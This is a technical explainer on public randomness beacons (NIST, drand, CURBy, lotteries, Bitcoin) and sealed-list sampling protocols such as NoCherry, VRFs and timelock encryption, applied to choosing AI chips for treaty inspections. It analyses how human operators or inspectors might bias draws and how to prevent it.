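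The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on a beacon in 2011. The cryptographer Ron Rivest had pointed out that public random numbers would be useful for auditing voting machines. NIST put a prototype online in September 2013 and a second version in 2018.

### NIST's beacon

Every minute, NIST's beacon publishes a record called a *pulse*. A pulse has 21 fields, and these matter most for a draw:

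| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | The earliest time at which the beacon may release the pulse |
| Local random value | 512 bits, made by hashing the output of at least two random number generators |
| Precommitment | The hash of the local random value in the next pulse |
| Previous output | The output value of the pulse before |
| Hour, day, month and year | The output values of the first pulses in those periods |
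| External value | Optionally, the hash of something outside NIST's control, such as a lottery result |
| Signature | NIST's signature on all the fields above |
| Output value | The hash of all the other fields, which users normally take as the random value |

The signature, which anyone can check, shows that the pulse came from NIST. Each pulse also contains the previous pulse's output value, which links the pulses into a chain. If someone alters the pulse for noon, its output value changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the 12:01 pulse. The forger would have to replace every later pulse too, including any that other people have saved. Two states that use the beacon should therefore each keep copies of the pulse they used and a later one.

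Ten years of pulses form a chain of about 5.3 million links. The hour, day, month and year fields provide shortcuts, so fewer than 200 pulses are enough to connect any two pulses 50 years apart.

None of this proves that the numbers were random. Users never see the output of the random number generators, so a dishonest operator could ignore the generators and publish any local random value. Kelsey and colleagues give the example of an operator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The results would look random to users, but anyone with the key could calculate every future local random value.

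A dishonest beacon operator has less control over the output value, because that value is a hash of the whole pulse, including the signature. But the operator can make many versions of a pulse and publish the one it prefers. Kelsey and colleagues consider hardware that can sign about a million versions a minute. In the earlier example, with 64 chips drawn from 100,000, about one version in 11 would give a cheating data center operator a clean sample. If the inspector's government ran the beacon, trying a million versions would give that government about a one-in-three chance of getting two particular chips into the same sample.

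An insider could also leak a local random value, because the beacon's computer creates it about a minute before publishing it. An intruder who controlled the clock and the database could make the beacon produce a day's pulses in an hour, then read them all and release them on schedule.

The external value limits how far ahead anyone can calculate a pulse's output. If a pulse includes Saturday's lottery result, nobody could have computed its output before Saturday. An operator could still try many versions of the pulse once the lottery result was known. Kelsey and colleagues suggest making the signing hardware wait between signatures, but outsiders could not check that it did.

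The beacon's users can cheat too. The beacon produces 1,440 pulses a day, and an inspector that could choose one after seeing them all would have a 60% chance of finding a pulse that selects a particular chip. Kelsey and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the time of the pulse and the whole selection procedure beforehand. If users haven't done this, they should use the noon pulse, preferably on the first of the month, because an unusual time looks suspicious.

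NIST planned to finish the reference document in 2022, but its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. The beacon's page, which NIST labelled "Version 2.0 Beta" in April 2026, describes a prototype that posts a new value every 60 seconds. A prototype may be good enough for a lottery, but two states would want a firmer commitment that the service will still be running for next year's inspection.

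### drand and the League of Entropy

A group of organizations called the League of Entropy runs the beacon drand, so it has no single operator. Cloudflare, an internet company, founded the group with seven other organizations in 2019, and members on four continents have since taken part. Drand's current network, quicknet, produces a value every three seconds.

Each value comes from a signature on the round number. The members have one public key in common, and each holds only a *share* of the matching secret key. A fixed number of members, the *threshold*, must cooperate to sign.

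A toy version with three members and a threshold of two shows how this works. Suppose the secret key is 7. The shares are points on a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 each time, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

- Member 1 holds 10.
- Member 2 holds 13, which leaves 2.
- Member 3 holds 16, which leaves 5.

To sign a round, each member hashes the round number. If the hash is 4, the full key would give the signature 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 6. Nobody can calculate this directly, so each member multiplies its own share by 4 and publishes the remainder. The three published remainders are 7, 8 and 9.

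Any two of these results fix a line, and the signature is the line's value at 0, which is the same whichever two members take part. Members 1 and 2 get 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. Members 2 and 3 get 3 × 8 − 2 × 9 = 6. Members 1 and 3 get (3 × 7 − 9)/2 = 6.

In this toy version, anyone could find the key by dividing the signature by the hash. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve instead of small numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent division. Its signature is called a threshold BLS signature, after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, and the final random value is the signature's hash.

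Each round has only one valid signature, because the key and the round number determine it. A member can't try a million versions, as NIST could, or change the result by choosing whether to take part. With some other kinds of signature, a signer can produce many valid signatures on the same message, so the members of a beacon built on them could choose among possible results.

A member also can't predict the next value alone. Member 1 knows only one point on the line, and a line through one point can start anywhere, so its share is compatible with every possible key. The same is true of any group below the threshold, because higher thresholds use curves that need more points to fix them. The members created the key jointly, so no computer ever held all of it. According to Cloudflare, each member contributed its own randomness to start the network, and Cloudflare's came from photographs of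 a wall of lava lamps.

However, if enough drand members collude to reach the threshold, they can calculate the value of any future round. The collusion could stay secret for years, because the published values would be the same as before. Unlike NIST's beacon, which adds new random numbers every minute, drand computes each value from only the original key and the round number, so a single theft of enough key shares would expose all future draws.

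drand can replace members without changing its public key, by giving new shares to a new group. This helps a beacon run for a long time, but it creates a risk from former members. If enough of them kept their old shares, they could still combine them and recover the key.

If too many members go offline, the beacon stops. With 20 members and a threshold of 11, eleven members could together predict the values, and ten could stop the beacon by leaving. Raising the threshold to 15 makes prediction harder, but then six members can stop it. A stoppage would be less harmful than a refusal in a commit-reveal exchange, because the missing round has only one possible value, so the network can produce it late without giving anyone a second draw.

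Karamuk and colleagues used the live quicknet beacon to test their protocol for sampling private data in their 2026 paper. They found that the "latest" round from a public relay, a server that passes on the beacon's values, often lagged behind the schedule. The parties to an inspection should therefore agree on which round to use, identified by its number. If they ask for the latest value instead, two computers may use different rounds and get different samples.

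### CURBy and entangled photons

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) is designed to show that its numbers did not exist before they were measured. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder launched it in 2025 as a free public service. They describe it as the first generator to produce verifiable random numbers from quantum entanglement.

CURBy uses an experiment called a Bell test. A source makes pairs of entangled photons and sends the two photons in each pair to separate stations. Each station randomly chooses one of two measurements and records a 0 or a 1. The test can be treated as a game that the stations win if they record different results when both chose the second measurement, and the same result otherwise.

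If the photons carried instructions that fixed their results in advance, the stations could win at most 75% of the time. For example, photons that always gave 0 would win unless both stations chose the second measurement. Quantum mechanics allows up to about 85%. The stations are too far apart for a signal at the speed of light to carry one station's choice to the other's photon in time. If they reliably score above 75%, the results can't all have been fixed in advance. Real equipment loses many photons, which brings the score much closer to 75%, so the beacon combines millions of trials to make one pulse of 512 bits.

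*Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (Kavuri et al., *Nature*, June 2025) describes the system. During its first 40 days, the system produced a pulse in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, a success rate of 99.7%. The organizations that run it record their steps in hash chains that include hashes from one another's chains. If one organization later rewrote its records, they would no longer match the hashes in the others' chains.

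The success rate is high, but failures occurred about once every two days, so an extra one would hardly be noticed and could hide a redraw. The inspection rules would have to specify the exact pulse to use and what happens if it is missing.

Ordinary random number generators can have hidden flaws, or a manufacturer can rig them so that it knows their output. The Bell test protects against this because the score would reveal whether the photons' results were fixed in advance. But NIST explains that such a test assures only the people who run it. Someone who controls both stations knows both choices of measurement, so they can make up results that win 85% of the time. A rival state would therefore have to put its own staff and equipment in the laboratory to benefit fully from the quantum source. NIST is also interested in methods that use a quantum computer to convince outside observers, which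 would in principle avoid this problem.

### Lottery numbers and stock prices

People who distrust every beacon can use numbers that someone else announces for another purpose. RFC 3797, a document that Donald Eastlake wrote in 2004, explains how to do this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, needed a fair way to pick ten volunteers for the committee that nominates its leaders. The method works as follows:

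1. The organizer publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names the sources of random numbers, such as next week's draws in certain lotteries.
2. When the results are out, everyone writes them in the same fixed format and joins them into one string.
3. A computer picks people from the list with hashes and remainders, much as Colorado picks ballots, and removes each person it has picked.

The fixed format matters because if one person writes a result as 7 and another writes it as 07, they will get completely different committees. Stock prices cause more of these mismatches because exchanges sometimes correct them and websites may round them differently.

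One lottery also gives a rather short seed. A game that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, so one draw provides about as much randomness as seven rolls of a ten-sided die. Three such lotteries provide as much as about 21 rolls, slightly more than Colorado uses for its election audits.

Lotteries are a respectable source of randomness because they have many suspicious customers and often independent observers. But Eddie Tipton rigged several American lotteries for years, and a state that wanted to influence an inspection might be able to put more pressure on its own lottery than he could. Stock prices have a similar weakness. *Bitcoin Beacon* (Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman, 2016) points out that someone could bribe the person who controls the display of prices to change the last digits. These digits hardly matter to traders, but changing them would change the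 whole sample.

### Bitcoin blocks

Bitcoin could serve as a beacon that no government or company runs. Its *miners* compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds a block of transactions to a public ledger and collects a reward. A new block appears about every ten minutes, and its hash is hard to predict. An operator and an inspector could agree to use the hash of a particular future block.

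A miner that finds this block can see the resulting sample before anyone else. If it dislikes the sample, it can throw the block away and let the race start again. Suppose a cheating operator has a share *p* of all mining power, and a fair draw would give it a clean sample with probability *e*. If it discards every unwelcome block it finds, its chance of escape is

e / (1 − p(1 − e)).

In the example with 64 chips, *e* is 0.094. A 20% share of mining power raises the operator's chance of escape to 0.115, and a 30% share raises it to 0.13. Either share would require an enormous amount of computing equipment for a small gain.

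Bribing miners would be more effective. A miner that discards a block loses a reward of 3.125 bitcoins plus fees, or a little over $312,500 if a bitcoin is worth $100,000. If every miner accepted bribes of that size, the operator would have to pay for an average of about ten discarded blocks, which would cost about $3 million. That is cheap if a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion. But the bribery would be hard to hide, because the chosen block would arrive more than an hour and a half late on average. Fewer than one block in 10,000 takes that long by chance.

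Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman also studied whether combining many blocks would solve the problem. In one method, each block contributes a 0 or a 1 and the majority decides the final bit. A manipulator who can afford to discard only a few blocks will rarely change the majority, and the parties can make the bias as small as they like by using more blocks.

This doesn't work against a manipulator with an unlimited budget. Bentov and colleagues proved that such a manipulator, with a share *p* of mining power, can always bias a bit by at least p/12, however the parties combine the blocks. The majority method can make manipulation easier. By discarding every unwelcome block it finds, a miner with 5% of the power can get the bit it wants about 51% of the time from a single block, but about 79% of the time from the majority of 1,001 blocks, which take about a week to mine. Discarding blocks for that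 week would lose the miner about 80 bitcoins in rewards, or $8 million at the same price, which many governments could afford.

### Which beacon rival states could accept

Suppose two rival states need a random seed to choose which AI chips to inspect in each other's data centers. The possible sources of that seed differ in who could interfere with them and what proof would remain afterward.

| Source | Who could predict it | Who could bias it | Who could stop it | What anyone could check ten years later |
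|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's beacon | NIST, or an intruder in its systems | NIST, by trying many versions of a pulse | NIST | That NIST signed the pulse and that it fits the chain |
| drand | Enough members to reach the threshold | Nobody, once the key is fixed | Enough members to leave the rest below the threshold | That the value is the only valid one for its round |
| CURBy | Staff who see the results before publication | A laboratory that invents data or claims a failure | The institutions that run it | That the published data lead to the published value |
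| Lottery results | An insider who rigs the draw | The same insider | The lottery company | Official records and newspapers |
| A Bitcoin block | The miner that finds it, shortly before publication | Miners that discard blocks | No small group | The block, in thousands of copies of the ledger |

NIST's beacon is a poor choice for an inspection that involves the United States, because the US government runs it. The other government could reasonably suspect tampering even if NIST behaved perfectly. NIST also published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number standard that the National Security Agency allegedly weakened.

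drand fits the problem best. Its values are also the easiest to check years later. If someone steals NIST's signing key in 2030, they can sign a false pulse for 2026, and the states would need their saved copies to expose it. A thief who stole drand's whole key could predict future rounds but could not make a second valid signature for an old one. The same applies to a future quantum computer that worked out the key from the public key.

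The membership still matters, because a government may be able to force organizations on its territory to hand over their shares. If 11 of 20 members are in one country and the threshold is 11, that country's government could learn every future sample. Its companies would then know which chips to keep free of violations.

The two states could instead run their own threshold beacon. Suppose each appoints six members and they jointly choose four neutral ones, with a threshold of nine. Neither state's six members can predict the values on their own, and if they walk out, the other ten can keep the beacon running. A state would have to win over three neutral members to predict the values, or two to stop the beacon. This takes more preparation than using the public network, but it doesn't depend on organizations outside the treaty that may lose interest in running a beacon.

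### Combining several beacons

If no single source is good enough, the parties can hash the values from several together. As with the two secret numbers in a commit-reveal exchange, one honest source is enough to make the result unpredictable, as long as nobody can choose the other sources' values after seeing the honest one's.

If the parties hash NIST's output together with the output of a beacon in the other country, the foreign operator can wait a few seconds for NIST's value and then try different values of its own until one gives a clean sample. This takes about 11 attempts on average. Even if NIST is honest, its beacon then provides no protection. Bentov and colleagues describe the same problem with closing prices from New York and Hong Kong, where someone at one exchange can wait for the other's prices before changing a digit.

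The precommitment field in NIST's format can prevent this. Kelsey and colleagues designed the field so that other beacons can use it too, and developers in Chile and Brazil have worked on compatible ones. To combine beacons A and B, a user does the following:

1. Before noon, publish a statement that names the beacons, the time and the procedure. Call its hash H.
2. Collect both pulses for noon by 12:00:45. Each contains the hash of that beacon's next local random value.
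3. Collect both pulses for 12:01, which reveal these values, and check them against the hashes.
4. Hash everything together to get the seed:

Z = hash(A₁ ‖ B₁ ‖ a₂ ‖ b₂ ‖ H)

Here A₁ and B₁ are the output values at noon, and a₂ and b₂ are the local random values from 12:01. The 45-second deadline ensures that the user has both commitments before either beacon may reveal its next value. So even a dishonest B has to fix b₂ before it learns a₂.

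B can still have the last-mover advantage, because a missing pulse cancels the attempt. Mell and colleagues note that NIST's format relies on reputation to deter this, since people will stop trusting a beacon that often fails. But a cheating operator might need only one failure a year, which would do little damage to the beacon's reputation.

Using drand last would solve most of this problem. Suppose the parties take NIST's output at noon and drand's value for 12:05. When NIST publishes its pulse, it can't know the drand value, so it gains nothing by trying different versions or by withholding the pulse. The drand members see NIST's value first, but they can't change their own, because drand's public key in effect commits them to all its future values. Even if enough members collude to reach the threshold, they learn the sample only when NIST publishes its pulse, five minutes before everyone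 else. To control the result, someone would need both NIST and enough drand members to reach the threshold.

The same order would help two states that want to contribute their own secret numbers. If both must open their numbers by noon and the drand value comes out at 12:05, they get the protection of a delay function without having to guess how fast the other side's computers are, as long as neither side controls enough drand members to compute the value early.

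However, adding sources makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If five beacons each miss a given pulse 0.3% of the time, as CURBy did at first, at least one will be missing in about 1.5% of draws. The parties should therefore agree, before anyone sees a value, on an ordered list of replacement sources and a deadline for switching to each. If they negotiated a replacement afterwards, each could calculate the sample that every available source would produce and argue for the source whose sample it preferred.

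## A full protocol applied to a register of chips

Even a perfect beacon value proves little if the operator can rewrite its register after seeing the value, or seal ten versions and keep the one that gives the sample it likes best. Karamuk and colleagues designed their protocol, NoCherry, to prevent both. It covers every step from sealing a list to checking the sample years later.

They built it mainly for private AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test questions for AI models, and its owner may keep the questions secret so developers can't train on them. Outsiders then can't judge the questions, and if the owner shows them 50, they can't tell whether it picked the best 50. A chip operator is in much the same position, because it has records it doesn't want to show and a strong interest in which ones the inspector sees.

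### From a sealed list to a sample

In NoCherry, the benchmark's owner plays the part of the operator. A draw goes like this:

1. The operator computes a salted commitment for each item.
2. It lists these commitments in order, adds the share of items to sample, a name for the audit and the number of the current beacon round, and signs the whole file. The hash of the signed contents, h_c, identifies the file everywhere.
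3. It sends the file to several servers that independent organizations run. Each server checks the signature and notes the time of arrival.
4. The drand beacon publishes a new value, ρ, and each server computes the sample from ρ and h_c.
5. Each server returns a *receipt*, a signed statement of the file, its arrival time, the beacon value and the sample.
6. The operator discloses the sampled items and their salts.

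The seed combines the beacon value with the hash of the file:

seed = HMAC-SHA256(ρ, tag ‖ h_c)

HMAC is a standard way to hash a message with a key, which here is the beacon value. The protocol then uses the seed and a counter to generate the numbers for the partial Fisher–Yates shuffle with rejection sampling.

An earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, used the beacon value alone as the seed of its shuffle, so the draw picked the same positions from every list of the same length in the same round. Suppose an operator has ten chips, two of them incriminating, and the draw picks two positions. The operator could register three versions of its list, with the incriminating chips at positions 0 and 1 in the first, 2 and 3 in the second, and 4 and 5 in the third. Two positions can't include an incriminating chip in all three versions, so at least one version is certain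 to pass. With h_c in the seed, each version gets its own sample, and the probability that at least one passes is 0.95. That is still far too high, so the protocol also needs a rule against registering several versions.

NoCherry can also select each item separately, by giving it a random number and including it in the sample if the number is low enough. This suits operators that register items one at a time, but the sample size then varies, so a fixed sample is the better choice for chips. With 100 items, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1%, the shuffle always selects one item, which is bad with probability 0.5. Separate selection picks at least one bad item with probability 0.395, mainly because it often selects nothing.

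Anyone with the receipts and the disclosed items can check the draw without contacting a server. They verify the signatures and the beacon value, check that the file arrived before the value was due, repeat the selection, and hash each disclosed item to confirm that it matches its commitment. A sampled item that the operator doesn't disclose counts as a failure.

### The anchor round

The servers don't communicate with each other, so they need a way to agree on which beacon value to use. Drand's quicknet network publishes a new value every three seconds, and different servers could use different values if each took the next one after the file arrived. If the file reached one server at 12:00:02 and another at 12:00:04, the first would use the value for 12:00:03 and the second would use the value for 12:00:06, so the operator would have two samples to choose from.

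The operator therefore writes the current round, called the *anchor round* or *a*, into the file before signing it. Every server uses round *a* + 2. If the operator signs at 12:00:01, the anchor is the round for 12:00:00, and the value for 12:00:06 determines the sample.

A server accepts the file only if its arrival time t satisfies two conditions, where T(a) is the scheduled time of round a:

T(a) ≤ t + 1 second

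T(a + 2) > t + 1 second

In the example, the server accepts files that arrive from 11:59:59 until just before 12:00:05. The start time stops an operator from naming a round far in the future and making the server wait for it. The cutoff matters more for security, because it ensures that the file arrives before the value exists, even if the server's clock is up to a second slow. If the file arrives too late, the server must reject it and may not switch to another round.

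### What the protocol assumes

NoCherry's guarantees depend on these assumptions:

- Nobody can forge the signatures or find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.
- HMAC gives results that look random to anyone who chose the message before the key existed.
- Too few drand members collude to reach the threshold.
- At least one server whose receipt the inspector requires reports arrival times honestly, with a clock within a second of the beacon's schedule.

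The last assumption is the weakest. A server that colludes with the operator can accept a file after the beacon value is published and sign an earlier time, and the receipt will not show this. The draft specification claimed that a server could backdate a file by at most about three seconds, but the 2026 paper drops this claim and concedes that the assumption is "close to the property one would like to prove". The defense is to require receipts from several servers, which would all have to sign a false time.

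Karamuk and colleagues suggest strengthening this by having the operator sign the beacon value of the anchor round as well as its number. The number alone doesn't show when the operator signed, because the schedule is public. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe and colleagues likewise put an outside party's random number into each commitment to show that it is recent. But a random value shows only that the operator signed after the value was released. To show that the file existed before the draw, someone still has to record its arrival, or the operator has to use an outside timestamping service.

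### How it performed

The anchor rule was tested with three servers and the live beacon. Without an anchor, the servers disagreed about the round in 211 of 420 trials, and 208 of those disagreements led to different samples. Arrival times were deliberately spread over up to three seconds, so real disagreements would probably be rarer.

They then ran 630 trials with an anchor, each sending one file to all three servers. The servers accepted 807 of the 1,890 submissions. All 807 used round a + 2, and no two accepting servers disagreed.

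Most of the rejected submissions came from 420 trials with a deliberate delay of one to six seconds after the anchor was chosen. The servers rejected 80% of these submissions and accepted none that were delayed by four seconds. When files were sent immediately, the servers still rejected 30% of those whose anchor came from a public relay's "latest" round, because the relay was often behind. That rate fell to 3% when the operator also used its own clock to work out the round.

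Computing time is not an obstacle. For 100,000 items, a laptop signed the file in 85 milliseconds and checked a receipt in 119 milliseconds. Checking 10,000 disclosed items took about a third of a second.

These results support the anchor rule more than they support the whole protocol. All three servers ran on a local testbed, so the tests did not measure delays across the internet or clocks that drift apart. The tests also used an older file format, and nobody has yet used the current one in production. The security arguments are sketches, not full proofs. Two states would want independent cryptographers to write full proofs and test the protocol with servers in different countries before relying on it.

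### Repeated registrations and abandoned draws

The anchor rule doesn't prevent hidden redraws, because an operator can register many versions of its list with the same anchor and show the inspector only the receipt whose sample is most favorable to the operator. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, five attempts raise the chance of hiding ten bad items from 0.35 to 0.88. With 50 bad items, the chance rises only from 0.0045 to 0.022.

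NoCherry gives each audit a name made up of the operator's public key, a title and a number. An honest server signs a receipt for only one file per name. Before the audit, the inspector decides on the name and on the servers whose receipts it will require. Suppose the inspector requires receipts from three servers, and the operator has bribed two of them. The bribed servers will sign receipts for any number of versions of the file, but the honest one will sign for only one, so only that version can get all three receipts.

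The operator could still abandon a draw. It learns the sample as soon as the beacon value is published. If it dislikes the sample, it can claim that one server never answered and try again under a new name. The excuse is plausible because, even with the better choice of anchor, 14 of the 140 immediate trials failed to get receipts from all three servers.

The inspector therefore asks every required server which files it holds under the old name. Any file that the operator signed under that name counts as the audit, and the operator fails the audit if it can't produce all the file's receipts. The operator may use a new name only if every server answers and none has a file under the old one. The inspector has to ask before the servers delete their files, which by default happens after a month in the draft specification.

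This rule is strict because even an honest operator fails if one server breaks down at the wrong moment. Karamuk and colleagues suggest choosing the sample with a later round, which gives the file more time to arrive.

The rule also doesn't protect anyone who accepts arbitrary names or keys. On the open internet, one person can create thousands of keys and pretend to be thousands of operators. This is much less of a problem for chips, because a treaty can list one key for each operator and one name for each month, and exclude all others.

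### A monthly draw of chips

This section adapts NoCherry to chips, which Karamuk and colleagues do not do. The adaptation is an untested illustration. It uses the earlier example of 100,000 chips, 3,630 of them incriminating, and a sample of 64.

The draw takes place on Monday, January 4, 2027. Quicknet's rounds have fixed times, so both sides can calculate years ahead that round 35,420,212 falls at noon UTC that day. They write this number into the agreement instead of using an anchor two rounds earlier.

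| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The operator closes its usage records for December. For each chip it writes an entry with the serial number, the location (building, rack and slot) and a *digest*, which is a hash of the chip's December records. It salts and hashes each entry. |
| 10:00 | It signs the list and sends it to three servers. The operator's government runs one, the inspector runs another, and a neutral organization runs the third. |
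| 11:00 | Registration closes. By now each server has sent both sides a signed slip with h_c and the time of arrival. |
| 11:45 | The operator stops moving or repairing chips. Inspectors are already at the doors. |
| 12:00 | Drand publishes the value. Each side runs its own program and gets 64 positions. |
| 12:05 | The two sides compare their lists. The operator opens the 64 entries, and the inspectors start sealing those chips. |

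The slips are an addition to the published protocol. A NoCherry server signs its receipt only after the beacon value is out, so an inspector that runs a required server could see the sample, withhold the receipt and make the operator fail. With slips, each server commits an hour before anyone can know the result. If a slip is missing at 11:00, the two sides can postpone the draw without giving anyone a second chance at it, as long as complaints made after noon don't count under the agreement. Karamuk and colleagues list a similar early record, a "signed pre-registration object", as future work.

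Running one server each also makes the weakest assumption easier to accept. The inspector knows when its own server received the file, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else's clock. An outsider would have to believe that at least one of the three told the truth.

The file for 100,000 chips is only about 6.7 megabytes. It hides the entries but not their number, so it reveals to all three servers how many chips the operator has. If that number must stay secret, the neutral server could receive only the hash h_c. It could not compute the sample from the hash alone, but it could still record when the list was fixed.

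The inspectors should seal all 64 chips before examining any of them. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, or about four per working day, eight inspectors would need two days to examine the sample. The operator could tamper overnight with any chip left unsealed.

Some chips will be broken or away for repair. NoCherry counts a sampled item that the operator can't produce as a failure, but if 1% of the chips are unavailable, 47% of honest samples will include at least one. NIST warns that procedures need to cover cases where a selected item is unavailable. The operator should therefore record any absent chip and its current location in the register before the draw, so that the inspector can go and see it there. If a replacement is needed, the shuffle can continue from the same seed to a 65th chip, so neither side chooses it.

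### What the commitment fixes

The digest stops the operator from replacing incriminating records with harmless ones after the draw, but this helps only if the records were true at 9:00. An operator with a month to edit December's records could commit to false ones. A daily commitment, like the mailbox declarations at nuclear fuel plants, would leave the operator only hours to edit each day's records.

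Suppose the operator commits to false records anyway and describes all 3,630 incriminating chips as idle. The inspector can expose this only with evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as the log inside the chip or records of network traffic. The operator then has to make the chip match the false record, by altering its log or replacing it with a clean chip that has a copied serial number. It can wait until after the draw to do this, when it has only two or three chips to deal with.

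A commitment therefore forces the operator to decide in advance everything it will claim, but it can still prepare some of the physical evidence later. Only seals, guards and a short lead time can prevent those physical changes, and finding chips that were never on the list still requires a physical count.

### Keeping the list hidden until arrival

The operator and the inspector learn from a public beacon, at the same moment, which chips will be inspected. This is fair, but the inspector must have people in place before the draw.

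With one data center, a team can wait at the doors until noon. But if the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over ten sites, a sample of 64 will almost always include chips at all ten, so the inspector would need ten teams in place every month. If one team came a day late, the operator would have a day to tamper with the six or so chips sampled at that site.

The inspector could instead mix in a secret of its own, much as in the delayed proof suggested for the OPCW. Before the year begins, it chooses a random number for each monthly draw and gives the operator a salted hash of each. The January seed then becomes

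seed = hash(ρ ‖ h_c ‖ v₁),

where v₁ is the inspector's secret for January. At noon on Monday the operator sees ρ but can't compute the list without v₁. The inspectors can travel on Tuesday, arrive on Wednesday and only then name the chips. Afterwards they open v₁, and the operator checks it against the earlier hash and repeats the draw. NIST describes this refinement for a different reason, which is to stop a dishonest beacon from predicting the result.

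The inspector can't steer the draw, because it fixed v₁ before it knew ρ. Even if a spy stole v₁ in December, the operator could not predict the draw, because the beacon value did not yet exist. The theft would let the operator learn the list on Monday instead of Wednesday, which is no worse than with a public draw but gives it two days before the team arrives.

The inspector sees only positions on a sealed list, so it can't tell which site holds position 41,207. Each site therefore needs its own register and its own sample. Each site also needs its own secret, because opening a shared one at the first site would reveal the lists for the other nine. Alternatively, the sites can share a secret if the inspector waits until the last visit to open it.

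### Verifiable random functions

A *verifiable random function* (VRF) replaces the stack of secret numbers with one secret key. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan (1999) introduced the idea in *Verifiable Random Functions*. The key holder turns any input into a random-looking output and a proof. Nobody else can compute the output, but anyone with the matching public key can check the proof.

For the January draw, the input would be the beacon value, h_c and the month. The inspector computes the output on Monday, uses it as the seed and keeps the proof until the team arrives.

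*RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, gives exact instructions for several versions. A toy example of the elliptic-curve version reuses the numbers from the drand example. The secret key is 7, and everyone keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The public starting number is 3, so the public key is 7 × 3 = 21, which leaves 10. If the input hashes to 4, the result is 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves 6. The seed is the hash of 6.

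The inspector must prove that the same key turns 3 into 10 and 4 into 6, without revealing the key:

1. It picks a random number, 5, and multiplies both 3 and 4 by it. The remainders are 4 and 9.
2. It hashes these together with the other public numbers. Suppose the hash is 2.
3. It calculates 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, which leaves 8, and publishes the result 6 with the numbers 2 and 8.

The operator calculates 8 × 3 − 2 × 10 = 4 and 8 × 4 − 2 × 6 = 20, which leaves 9. These are the remainders from the first step, so hashing them again gives 2 and the proof is valid. If the inspector had claimed a result of 5 instead of 6, the second calculation would have left 0, and with a real hash the check would almost certainly fail. (As with drand, the real version uses points on an elliptic curve instead of small numbers.)

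For a given key and input, the inspector can prove only one output. This property, called *uniqueness*, stops it from preparing two lists and choosing between them. But some versions, including the one based on RSA, an older encryption method, guarantee uniqueness only if the key is properly made. Goldberg and colleagues forbid using the RSA version where the key's maker might cheat. Giunta and Stewart (2024) point out that a dishonest party may also craft a key whose outputs favor certain results. The elliptic-curve version protects against this if the operator checks the public key and the input is unpredictable, which the beacon value ensures.

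The beacon value is also the best protection against collusion. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) warns that publishing a VRF's public key fixes all its outputs, so a key holder who colludes with whoever chooses the input can try many inputs in advance. If a chip draw used a VRF with only h_c as its input, and an official sold the secret key to the operator, the operator could try new salts until it found a register with a clean sample, which would take about 11 attempts. Including a beacon value published after the register is fixed prevents this, because the operator can't compute the sample while it can still change the salt.

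Yeoh and colleagues propose a replacement that needs no secret key to generate the randomness. A quantum computer runs random circuits derived from the latest blockchain block and must post its results before an ordinary computer could simulate them. The results are then tested for fresh randomness, and an ideal quantum computer would score about 1 on this test and a simple fake about 0. The method may be useful where no trustworthy beacon exists, but checking the results takes a lot of computing. It would add little to a chip draw that already uses drand.

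The table compares the three ways to draw the chips.

| | Beacon only | Beacon and secret numbers | Beacon and VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the operator learns the list | At the same time as the inspector | When the inspector names the chips | When the inspector names the chips |
| What the inspector fixes beforehand | Nothing | One hash for each draw | One public key |
| What a thief could learn | Nothing early | The lists whose secrets were stolen | Every future list, once its beacon value is out |
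| When the operator can check the draw | Immediately | After the inspector opens the secret | After the inspector shows the proof |

For one large site, the beacon alone is simplest. Separate secret numbers are probably better than a VRF for monthly inspections, because 12 hashes a year are no burden and one theft wouldn't necessarily expose every draw. A VRF makes more sense for hundreds of sites with frequent draws.

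### Skipped and leaked draws

Hiding the list from the operator gives the inspector a new way to cheat. The inspector knows the sample before it has to act, so it can skip the inspection if the sample doesn't interest it and give a false excuse, such as a cancelled flight.

Suppose there are 12 draws a year, and the inspector can make only four visits and wants to see a particular rack of 72 chips. If it fixes the four months in advance, its chance of reaching the rack during the year is 0.17. If it sees each sample before deciding whether to visit, the chance rises to more than 0.4. But an operator could also tell a corrupt inspector which positions on the sealed list were incriminating, and the inspector could then protect the operator by skipping every visit that would expose them.

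The remedy is for the inspector to open every scheduled draw, whether or not anyone visited. On the last day of each month, the inspector publishes that month's secret or VRF proof and both sides compute the list, so a skipped draw is as visible as a completed one. The operator has already committed to the chips' usage records, so the inspector's superiors can still ask for the records of the chips it should have examined, although the chips themselves may have changed by then.

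*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* describes a similar procedure, in which a checker examines a supplier's source code on behalf of a customer. At the start, the checker sends the supplier an encrypted random seed for each round. In each round, the checker hands over the key to that round's seed, and the supplier confirms that the checker used that seed.

Opening the draws doesn't always prove that a skip was dishonest. If the rack appears in only one of the year's 12 lists, and that month was one of the four with a visit, this would happen by chance one time in three. A treaty should therefore also limit the gains from skipping. It could fix the months of visits in advance, or count each missed visit against the inspector's quota.

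The inspector might refuse to open a skipped draw. *Timelock encryption* can remove this option, because it produces a message that nobody can read until a set time. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes such a system built on drand. The inspector could encrypt its January secret to a drand round on January 31 and give the encrypted secret to the operator before the draw. When drand publishes that round's signature, the operator can use it to decrypt the secret, even if the inspector objects.

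The operator can't tell beforehand whether the encrypted message contains the right number. If the number revealed on January 31 doesn't match the earlier hash, the treaty would have to treat the mismatch as a refusal to open. The secret would also stay locked if drand shut down. A group of drand members large enough to reach the threshold could read it early.

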